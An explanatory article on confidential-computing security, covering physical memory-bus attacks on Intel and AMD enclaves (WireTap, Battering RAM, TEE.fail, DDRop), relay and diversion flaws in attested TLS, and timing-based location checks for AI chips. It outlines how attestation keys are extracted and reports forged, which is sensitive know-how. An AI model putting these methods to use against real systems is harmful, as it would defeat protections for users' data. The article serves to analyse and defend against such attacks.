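The first version of SGX, for personal computers, gave every 64-byte block of memory a version number that changed with each write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the encryption formula for schemes of this kind as

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address, version),

where AES is a standard cipher that also takes a secret key. Writing the same value twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts, because the version has changed in between. The engine also stored a message authentication code (MAC) with each block, a short checksum that only someone with the key can compute. If an attacker put back an old block, its MAC wouldn't match the current version number.

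The chip had no room for all the version numbers, so it kept them in the same memory as the data, where an attacker could try to put back an old version number too. The engine therefore protected groups of version numbers with further counters, and groups of those counters with more counters, in a tree whose top never left the chip.

Johnson and colleagues write that each extra level of the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight but added another memory access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to 1 terabyte. That 2,048-fold increase would take four more levels. The version numbers alone, at 64 bits for every 64-byte block, would also occupy an eighth of the memory, or 128 gigabytes per terabyte.

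Intel's server chips dropped the version numbers and the tree. They use AES-XTS, an encryption mode designed for disks. It is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic.

Johnson and colleagues designed replacement defences against malicious software, but stated that the new engine gives no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. They claimed secrecy only against attackers who see the ciphertext once, not against those who watch it while the system is changing the data. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a more secure server design, likewise identifies freshness, meaning protection against replay, as the guarantee that Intel gave up for speed and scale.

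### What equal ciphertexts reveal

Suppose a program works through a 128-bit secret number two bits at a time and writes each of the 64 pieces to the same address. Each piece has one of four values, so with deterministic encryption only four different ciphertexts can appear at that address. Someone watching the wires might see 9C, 41, 9C, E7 and so on.

The observer can't decrypt any of them, but can see that the first and third pieces are equal. Once all four ciphertexts have appeared, there are only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match them to the four values. The observer has reduced 2¹²⁸ candidates for the secret to 24 without learning anything about the encryption key. If the program had earlier written known values to that address, the observer could have recorded the ciphertext for each value and would not need to guess. With version numbers, the 64 ciphertexts would show no such pattern.

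This matters for attestation because of how Intel's enclaves sign. Their signature algorithm, ECDSA, combines a private key *d* with a new secret random number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the message, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*)/*k*

and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime. Since *r*, *s* and *h* are public, anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation and calculate *d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*)/*r*. Sony lost the PlayStation 3 key because it used the same *k* repeatedly. Intel's software chose a new *k* each time, as it should, but processed it a few bits at a time, using each piece to select an entry from a table. An observer who can match the ciphertext of the selected entry to a dictionary of the table learns that piece of *k*. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature.

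### Four attacks in a year

An interposer is a board that sits between a memory module and its socket. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) showed that watching the memory's wires could reveal an enclave's secrets. The attack used memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted, to follow which data a program was using. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 also undermined the attestation itself.

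WireTap, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed on 30 September 2025, only observed the memory traffic. According to Intel (2025), it built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to predictable plaintexts. It targeted SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the team had a signing key in less than 45 minutes. The essay also reports that Intel's own verification software accepted the SGX reports the team forged with the key. One forged report got them into the test network of Secret, a blockchain that promises private transactions, where they received a secret seed meant only for trusted machines.

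Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with DDR4 memory instead of just observing it. Its interposer made two addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker's software could reach protected memory through an address that the processor did not block. Intel's firmware checked for such aliases at start-up, but according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the interposer evaded the check by behaving normally during it and redirecting addresses afterwards. The attackers could then read and write SGX memory, which put attestation keys within reach. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros and bypassed the fixes that Intel and AMD had made after an earlier attack by the same team.

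TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by the WireTap researchers, extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", meaning it had all current security updates. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. To demonstrate this, they produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The Ritual engineer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

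The same team also attacked AMD's newest server chips, which prevent the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. That defence doesn't cover the wires, and the researchers recovered a signing key from a standard cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine. The key belonged to the customer's software, not to the AMD chip, which signs attestation reports with a different key. With their forged Intel reports, the researchers could run AI workloads without any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation by using the report of a GPU in another computer.

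De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged an attestation report without stealing a key. Their interposer drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, and the processor doesn't detect this. The previous contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly because the encryption doesn't record their age, so the processor reads authentic but outdated data.

The researchers applied this to the tables that define which parts of memory belong to a TDX virtual machine. Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table by filling it with empty entries. When those writes vanish, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left there, and the attacker's own virtual machine gains access to memory it should not be able to reach. It can then overwrite that memory, including the record of its own launch measurement. The attacker replaces the hash of a backdoored program with the hash of an approved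 one and requests a report, and the processor signs the false measurement with its real key.

Such a report passes every check on the hospital's list, because the certificate is valid, the nonce is fresh and the signature comes from the genuine chip. The earlier proof about attestation assumed that only the device has the key and that it measures its software accurately. TEE.fail broke the first assumption, and DDRop broke only the second. A stronger signature algorithm or a better-hidden key would therefore not have helped against DDRop.

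| Attack | Main targets | Protection the attack exploited the lack of | Result | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Ciphertexts that change with each write | Forged SGX reports | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Integrity against redirected addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory | Under €50 |
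| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on "UpToDate" Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Ciphertexts that change with each write | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and a customer's key on AMD | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Up-to-date Intel TDX, also SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Freshness | A genuinely signed TDX report with a false measurement | $159 in parts |

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team could read another customer's memory only in TDX's default mode, "logical integrity". They did this partly by corrupting the victim's settings, with a 50% chance per attempt of switching on a debugging feature that lets the hypervisor read everything. The optional "cryptographic integrity" mode adds a MAC and stops one virtual machine from tampering with another's memory in this way. It doesn't stop the attacker from forging the measurement,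 because the record they alter belongs to their own virtual machine and uses that machine's key.

### From $170,000 to $159

Before 2025, users of confidential computing could argue that attacks on the memory wires needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace a common estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment to Lee's team. They built their own for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, including a signal analyser that was cheap because it was outdated. DDRop's equipment cost $159, less than a thousandth of the original estimate.

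The figures don't measure quite the same thing. The $159 covers the parts for one DDRop system when someone builds ten, and excludes assembly and the research behind the design. That research was probably by far the largest cost, but De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the design, so the next attacker doesn't have to pay for it again. The equipment also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down and so were easier to notice.

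Even $170,000 was never much of a barrier to attacking valuable targets. Chuang and colleagues put the market value of Secret's currency at $57 million, and every machine that validated its transactions held the same master key. An attacker couldn't have stolen all of that, but $170,000 was only 0.3% of it. A threat model that relies on equipment being expensive needs to compare its price with the attacker's potential gain, and to allow for the price falling while the chip is in use.

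### What the makers promised

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel pointed to the 2021 paper and said that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. After TEE.fail, Intel wrote in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position hadn't changed. AMD told customers that both kinds of attack were out of scope and that it planned no fixes, in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

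The record supports them on the narrow point. TEE.fail works by watching ciphertext while the system is changing the data, and Johnson and colleagues had excluded almost exactly that case four years earlier. A careful customer who read the exclusion could have concluded that the chip's report was worth little if the machine's owner was hostile.

An administrator with a password and a technician with access to the rack are both insiders, but Intel's written scope for TDX covers only the administrator. Few customers would have concluded this from Intel's other descriptions of the product. The introduction to the 2021 paper says that cloud companies would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us" with their data. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), an Intel article published after TEE.fail, states that TDX aims to protect sensitive work even against "malicious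 insiders".

Intel designed these chips for use in guarded buildings, but several blockchain networks let anyone join who could present a valid report from a machine anywhere in the world. The networks were therefore relying on chips held by strangers with a financial motive to break them. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, used TDX so that its participants wouldn't have to trust the operators of its machines. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit, undetected, by trading ahead of other people's transactions.

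Makers sometimes release updates for attacks they consider out of scope, as AMD did for another attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The responses differ mostly because AMD could fix its flaw in firmware. Intel has told Chuang's team that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so those chips will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

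### Does a guarded building solve the problem?

The makers' best argument is that their customers' servers are in secure data centres. The Ritual engineer describes a Google data centre with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Installing an interposer there would take several knowing participants, any of whom might talk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks that trying to remove the host from the list of trusted parties was a bad goal from the start. In her view, confidential computing is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data, and a company that stole from its customers would risk a business worth billions.

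De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that an attacker needs only one brief visit and can do the rest in software. A contractor could make that visit, or someone could fit the board while the server is in transit. A government could also compel the cloud company to let its agents in. The Ritual engineer considers legal compulsion a greater danger than a break-in and suspects that chip makers keep the root keys of every processor, which a government could demand. Johnson and colleagues partly confirm this suspicion, reporting that Intel stores a copy of the root key from which it derives the PCK. Someone with that copy could forge a chip's reports but not decrypt its memory.

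One reader of the essay asked whether it meant that the technology doesn't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer answered that current chips can't be trusted when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, but a large cloud company can vouch for who has custody of it. According to the essay, this still leaves the customer exposed to the government of the country where the machine is located.

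Guards also do nothing against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes extracting the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. XCA's attack, from September 2026, reroutes the security processor's memory traffic to a device under the attacker's control, so that SEV-SNP starts without essential protections. A malicious hypervisor can then forge valid reports. Makers do treat such flaws as their responsibility. For an earlier routing problem, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates and the version numbers a verifier should look for in a report.

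For a bank that rents servers from a large American company, the attacks on memory add modestly to the risks it already runs. They are a more serious problem for an export-control agency checking chips in a foreign data centre, or for a state verifying a rival's compliance with a treaty, because the operator being checked controls the site's security. Any such operator can easily afford a $159 interposer that takes minutes to install, and has no reputation with the verifier to lose by using it.

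### Adding proof of who holds the machine

The quickest repair is to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. A verifier can identify each processor by a unique identifier in its report or in the maker's certificate. A forger with a stolen PCK can't substitute another chip's identifier, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The repair assumes that whoever compiled the list checked the machines properly and that nobody has moved them since. According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had such controls or added them.

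Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, turns the list into certificates. An organisation such as a bank or a cloud company signs the identifier of each processor it manages. The verifier does the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report is one the organisation has signed. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

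Those tests measured speed and didn't include an attempt to cheat. The threat model also excludes attackers who get physical access to the organisation's own machines, whether through careless management or by tampering before delivery. If an attacker extracted a key from a server and then sold the server to a bank, it would therefore be up to the bank to prevent the attack. Sakurai suggests resetting machines on arrival, which on Intel's platform generates new keys. With TEE Anchor, the verifier relies on the organisation rather than the chip, so the system is useful only to the extent that the verifier trusts the organisation.

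Large cloud companies could give this kind of assurance themselves, but when the Ritual engineer compared them, only some did. Microsoft's Azure signed a statement that a virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google signed no such statement for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. It also published its firmware, so anyone with a TDX server could run it in a basement and produce a report that looked exactly like one from Google. Amazon signed its reports, but its Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory, so customers have to trust Amazon completely. Intel has designed a scheme much like TEE Anchor for its own processors, and Sakurai reports that the company now ships it with its attestation software.

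*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get evidence that the processor is physically in the cloud company's machine, even if the software that runs the machine is malicious. The method adds a report from a second security chip, a Trusted Platform Module certified by the cloud company. Both chips record hashes of the software that started up, and the verifier checks that the two records agree and refer to each other. The team proved that an attacker who controls the host software can't combine reports from different machines. Sakurai objects that the second chip has its own vulnerabilities and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond.

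Rezabek and colleagues' proof assumes that the cloud company protects the machine's case and issues honest certificates. They argue that a company caught attacking its own servers would lose more in future business than it could gain. This argument is reasonable for Google, but it offers no assurance about a data centre owned by a government or by a company it can direct.

An alliance of blockchain projects, also called Proof of Cloud, tries to confirm where a processor is without relying on the operator's word. Human witnesses visit a data centre, confirm that a particular processor is there and record it in a shared register. This was the only tier of the scheme working when the Ritual engineer reviewed it, and visiting every processor doesn't scale. A visit also shows only where the machine was that day. The alliance plans to add continuous monitoring, and a verifier might check a machine's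 distance by timing its replies.

A verifier that needs a correct result rather than secrecy can also give the same work to several operators and compare their answers. The Ritual engineer notes that one honest operator is then enough to expose a false result, so adding operators strengthens the check. However, each added operator that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak.

### Restoring what the chips gave up

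All these repairs try to keep attackers away from the memory, while Intel's cryptographic integrity mode strengthens the memory protection itself. The mode is available on Intel's two most recent generations of server processors. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that the memory encryption engine computes a MAC for every 64-byte block and checks it when the processor reads the block back. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. But a MAC without a version number can't detect a replay, because an old block comes back with its old MAC, which still matches. DDRop forged its measurement in this mode too.

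Full protection would require something like the version numbers that Intel abandoned, with overhead low enough for servers. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that splits data into shares, and reports that it prevents replays while running about 10% slower than AES-XTS. If that figure holds up in a commercial chip, the slowdown is minor for a verifier whose opponent owns the server, though a cloud company with thousands of servers and no such opponent may find it too large. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such hardware, noting that Intel discontinued the older, more resistant form of SGX partly because it was slow.

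Memory encryption with freshness guarantees would block attacks on the wires between the processor and its memory. The data would still be unencrypted inside the processor, where an owner with a laboratory could look for it.

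## Attested connections: genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An unforgeable report doesn't protect the hospital's patient records if the records go to a machine other than the one that signed it. The hospital sends them over an encrypted connection, so the report must be tied to that connection. Most designers combine attestation with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and call the result attested TLS. Meta, for example, uses it when WhatsApp sends messages to AI software on Meta's servers. Meta promises that sharing messages with this system, Private Processing, "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else".

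### Where the report meets the connection

TLS begins with an exchange called the handshake, which gives the client and server a shared secret key and shows the client which server it has reached. With attestation added, a slightly simplified handshake works as follows.

1. The hospital's computer, the client, picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ and a nonce. The number *g* is public, but nobody can feasibly work back from *g*ˣ to *x*.
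2. The server picks its own secret *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both sides can now compute *g*ˣʸ, while an eavesdropper who has seen only *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ can't. They derive a handshake key from *g*ˣʸ and encrypt the rest of the handshake with it.
3. The server sends its public key and its attestation report.
4. The server signs a hash of the conversation so far with the matching private key.
5. Both sides derive the application key from *g*ˣʸ and all of the server's handshake messages. The hospital encrypts the records with this key and sends them.

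The attested software can put any value in a blank field of the report, and the chip signs this value together with the measurement. Designers create the binding by choosing what goes into the field. In *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel researchers introduced RA-TLS, which fills the field with a hash of the server's public key. The attested software generates the key pair itself, so in theory nothing else can produce the signature in step 4. The researchers knew that without a binding, a compromised machine could present another machine's properties as its own.

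An RA-TLS server produces its report before the handshake, so the client can't be sure that the report is fresh. A draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had the server produce the report during the handshake, with a nonce from the client in the blank field. A third option is to produce it afterwards, which requires an extra exchange of messages. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, favoured attestation during the handshake because it seemed to offer both high security and low delay. Sardar's later work showed that it does not offer high security.

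### How ProVerif searches for attacks

That work used symbolic analysis, an automated search for attacks that assumes the cryptography is perfect. The tool was ProVerif, which Bruno Blanchet introduced in 2001.

A user gives ProVerif a short program for each party, describing the messages the party sends and the checks it makes. The user also supplies rules for the cryptography, for example that decrypting a message with the right key returns the original text. Since no other rule recovers the text, the attacker in the model can't guess keys or exploit a weak cipher. This attacker can read, block, alter and invent any message on the network, and the user can grant it extra powers, such as knowledge of a leaked key. The user then writes the security goal as a formula.

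ProVerif may prove the formula holds for any number of simultaneous connections, or it may find a counterexample, a sequence of messages that makes the formula false. Sometimes it does neither, because it simplifies the problem and can lose detail it needs to decide.

"No attack found" is therefore strong evidence only if ProVerif has completed a proof. Even then, the proof covers only the goal the user wrote down, and the protocol can still fail a goal the user left out.

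### Diversion to another genuine machine

The IETF's TLS working group had been asked to adopt the draft, and the group has a process for deciding which proposals need formal analysis. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) reported that version 8 of the draft broke TLS's check on the server's identity. The full study, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), found the same problem in RA-TLS.

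An ordinary TLS certificate connects a public key to a name, such as a web address. Both designs send the attestation report in place of this certificate, so the client learns what software is at the other end but not whose machine it is. In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls part of the network can redirect the client to any machine that runs the same software in a protected environment. The report is true and comes from the machine that receives the data, but the client meant to reach a different one.

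Diversion is harmful because these machines don't all protect their data equally well. An attacker who has broken the protection of one machine anywhere in the world can divert other servers' clients to it. If a client accepts any of 100,000 machines, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.5%. Daniel Genkin, who worked on the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, describes the user's position in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*: "I don't even have a way to verify where the server is."

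### Relaying a report into another connection

In a relay attack, the report describes a genuine, healthy machine, but the client's data goes to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail*, looked for such attacks in designs that attest during the handshake. They started from a model in which diversion was already fixed, so anything they found would be a separate problem. Their new goal was a precise statement of what binding should achieve:

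> If a client accepts a report on a connection with key *K*, and a server produced that report for a connection with key *K*′, then *K* = *K*′.

The goal has three levels, depending on which key *K* stands for. *K* is the shared secret *g*ˣʸ at level 1, the handshake key at level 2 and the application key at level 3. A protocol that meets the goal at one level also meets it at the levels below. The hospital needs level 3 because the application key encrypts its records.

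The simplest counterexample applies to a design that puts only the client's nonce in the blank field.

1. The client opens a connection to the attacker, believing it to be the server, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens a second connection to a genuine server and sends the same nonce.
3. The genuine server returns a valid report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client, which accepts it.

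The client's connection has key *K*, which the attacker knows, while the report belongs to a connection with key *K*′. The formula is false, and the attacker can read whatever the client sends without stealing a key or breaking a chip.

Adding the server's public key to the field blocks this version, because the attacker can't produce the signature in step 4 of the handshake without the server's private TLS key. Getting that key normally means compromising the machine that holds it. An attacker who has the key can sign the handshake on their own connection and attach a genuine report obtained from the server.

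The team compared four values that designers might put in the field, and three combinations of them. One value, the early exporter, is a number that both sides compute from the client's first message. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks.

| Contents of the blank field | Used by | Includes the server's key? |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | None named | No |
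| Early exporter | None named | No |
| Server's public key | None named | Yes |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design | Yes |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the IETF draft | Yes |

Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, and Cocos AI are products for running software in confidential computing environments. The prototype came from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

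Changing the report's contents is unlikely to reach level 3. Both sides derive the application key from the server's handshake messages, which include the report, so the server can't compute the key until the report is finished and therefore can't include the key in it. The team proposed a change to the handshake that reaches level 2, and thinks level 3 may be impossible for attestation during the handshake alone.

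### What earlier reviewers had missed

Several groups had examined these designs without finding the flaw. Intel's researchers had named relay attacks in 2018 and believed that binding the report to a key would prevent them. The security firm Trail of Bits assessed Meta's system in 2025. Sardar (2026) writes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that the firm's review didn't use formal methods and missed the relay attacks.

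Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the ProVerif study of diversion missed them too. Its goals concerned the server's identity, and none required the report to belong to the connection that carries the data. ProVerif found the problem after the researchers wrote that requirement as a formula, so the discovery was mainly due to the formula. "The report is bound to the connection" sounds like a single property, and an engineer could reasonably have thought that including the server's key satisfied it.

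A formal analysis can also need correction. In March 2026, Sardar reported that all seven methods failed even at level 1. The team later concluded that the early exporter helps to reach that level. The correction doesn't help the hospital, which needs level 3.

### How serious is CVE-2026-33697?

The team told an affected company about the flaw in October 2025. The flaw, which affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, received the public identifier CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026. The vulnerability database OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 (high). The attack would expose and corrupt data severely, but it is complex and requires local access. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) adds that no complete workaround existed, although measures such as keeping firmware up to date would make the key harder to extract.

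A protected machine's private TLS key can leak while the chip's protections still work. An operator might create the key elsewhere and load it at start-up, or a bug might expose it. Sardar and colleagues also mention AMD processors that could return poor random numbers while signalling success, which might make a key guessable. An attacker who has the key can use it from another computer without further access to the protected machine's memory. Kolga and Albers (2026) single out the same key in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, a post on a Google Cloud forum.

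Sardar's stronger argument is that a stolen private key also lets an attacker impersonate a server in ordinary TLS. Attestation was supposed to give the client extra protection, but in these designs it failed to do so once the key was stolen. This matters most when the client distrusts the operator. The memory attacks on AMD's chips recovered a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, so a dishonest operator with the right equipment could probably get the private key needed for impersonation.

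The evidence about particular products is less direct. The researchers analysed models of the designs and say they took no data from real systems. Cocos AI's developers publicly acknowledged the attack, which supports the finding for their product. The claim that WhatsApp's system is vulnerable depends on Meta's published design and on whether an attacker can get the key. Meta's updated design is harder to attack than its earlier one, which used only a nonce.

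*Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most recent account of repairs. By then, Cocos AI had switched to attestation after the handshake, the consortium had archived its prototype, and the IETF draft's authors had withdrawn it. Sardar's team still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Contrast had received another vulnerability identifier for relay attacks in September, and OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) rates the vulnerability as critical. Version 1.16.0 offers an optional workaround based on a list of hardware identifiers, but Sardar's team objects that users must trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right ones.

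Sardar and colleagues also count 20 published vulnerabilities, with scores up to 9.6, and call this kind of attestation one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are limited evidence for that comparison. The 9.6 is for a flaw in how Contrast checks software images, which is separate from the binding problem. TEE.fail and DDRop have no scores because the chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope, so the lack of scores doesn't mean those attacks are milder.

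### Borrowing another computer's GPU

AI servers do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent Nvidia models can sign their own attestation reports. A client therefore needs a second binding, between the server's main processor and the GPU. Normally the software in the protected virtual machine checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU. The client relies on that software because the main processor's report contains a measurement of it.

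The forged Intel reports in TEE.fail removed this safeguard, so Chuang and colleagues could pass off the report of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own without extracting a key from the GPU. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the distant GPU can sign a fresh one.

For someone checking a claim about an AI model, the GPU's report shows only that the attacker can get answers from a genuine GPU somewhere, not that the model is running on it. A dishonest operator might use one protected GPU to answer for many unprotected ones, unless the verifier noticed the same GPU identity appearing too often.

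### Attesting after the handshake

The main proposed repair for attested TLS is to produce the report after the handshake. Both sides then know the connection's secrets and can derive an exporter value from them, a number that differs for every connection. The server puts this value in the report's blank field together with a fresh nonce, and the client compares it with its own before sending any data. An attacker in the middle has two connections with two different exporter values, so a report relayed from the genuine server contains the wrong one, even if the attacker has stolen the TLS key.

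The extra exchange adds the delay that Sardar had hoped to avoid in 2024. Sardar now argues that attesting during the handshake saves little, because a long-lived connection needs new reports later anyway. Sardar co-wrote the draft that proposes attestation after the handshake, so this isn't a neutral comparison. But researchers outside the group have reached similar conclusions about the underlying weakness. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designs by how long a stolen secret remains useful. If the report certifies a long-lived key, a thief can use that key on many new connections.

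Their alternative, TLSLatch, attests that the server's *g*ʸ for the current connection came from inside the protected machine, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key is then not enough, because the attacker would also need this connection's *y*. TLSLatch works with existing applications and TLS software. In the team's tests, it completed small requests 57% to 66% faster than a widely used open-source gateway that wraps one TLS connection inside another.

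Headlines such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) suggested a broader failure. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the researchers broke one way of constructing a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. This is right about the relay attacks, in which every report is genuine and the chip works as its maker promised. But a customer who relies on a product needs both the hardware and the protocol to work.

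Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a different approach. Its software attests each protected machine first, gives a shared secret only to machines that pass, and uses that secret to build the connection. Van Lare argues that an impostor could not authenticate without the secret. This holds as long as every machine keeps it secret. An attacker who extracts it from one machine can impersonate the others, much as one compromised machine is enough for a diversion attack. The system must also deliver the secret to the right machine, which requires its own binding.

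None of these repairs helps against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, who can write any exporter value into a forged report. Even a perfect binding doesn't show that the machine at the other end is safe from its owner. Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack, and that TEE Anchor's signed list of an organisation's processors prevents this. The list is a useful addition to the binding, but it doesn't stop software-only attacks.

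### Formal analysis becomes part of the standard

The IETF has since created a working group for attested TLS called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, describes it as the first group in the IETF's history with formal analysis in its charter. In a draft of that charter, the IETF says the group "will engage with the research community" on formal analysis of its protocols, but doesn't require a completed proof before the group publishes a protocol. The draft does require the protocol to bind reports to the TLS connection and to allow fresh evidence for each connection.

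The charter doesn't prohibit attestation during the handshake either. At a November 2025 meeting, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, IETF area director Paul Wouters advised settling the use cases first because "nothing is excluded at this point". By late September 2026, the group had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals. Two competing protocols, one that attests during the handshake and one that does so afterwards, were still individual proposals. A revision of the first had changed what goes into the report, but Sardar's team says the new version still allows relay attacks because the added value doesn't depend on a secret shared by the client and the server.

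## Locating AI chips by signal delay

Attestation can show that a client has reached a genuine machine without showing which country the machine is in. The leading proposal for checking the country is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied this idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They rejected two better-known methods for use against anyone with a strong motive to cheat. A chip could work out its position from GPS signals, but these may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. A verifier could also infer the position from the chip's internet address or nearby wireless networks, but one researcher defeated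 a method of this kind for less than $120.

### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

The delay-based method uses trusted servers at known places, or landmarks.

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, after a time *t*, and checks the signature.

If the chip is at distance *d*, the signals have covered at least 2*d* in that time. If they can't travel faster than *v*, then

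*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Suppose a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, which gives a maximum distance to the chip of 1,000 km. In a vacuum it travels at about 300,000 km per second, which gives 1,500 km.

Only the 1,500 km figure is a security bound. The 1,000 km figure assumes the attacker uses ordinary fibre, but radio waves travel through air at almost the vacuum speed of light. Financial traders already send data between Chicago and the New York area over chains of microwave towers because this is faster than fibre. With a similar link, a chip 1,400 km away could answer within 10 milliseconds, and a verifier who relied on the fibre figure would wrongly place it within 1,000 km.

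The landmark has to do all the timing, because the chip's operator may control the machine's clock. Brass and Aarne also describe a version in which the chip's message includes the current time, so that the landmark can calculate how long one trip took. In that version, an operator who controls the clock could set it a few milliseconds fast and make the trip look shorter.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one is compatible with any distance the signal could have covered in that time. If a landmark in Beijing waits 200 milliseconds for a reply, the chip may be in Texas, or it may be next door with an operator who is delaying its traffic, so the slow reply can't prove that the chip is outside China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location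 verification is the new export control battleground* that a quick reply means officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". To exclude China, they need a reply fast enough to prove that the chip is close to a landmark elsewhere.

| Landmark | Place to exclude | Approximate distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.7 milliseconds |
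| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 milliseconds |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a signal takes 3 milliseconds to travel there and back over a direct fibre link. An honest operator in Kuala Lumpur has 10 milliseconds to spare, while one in Gdańsk has almost none.

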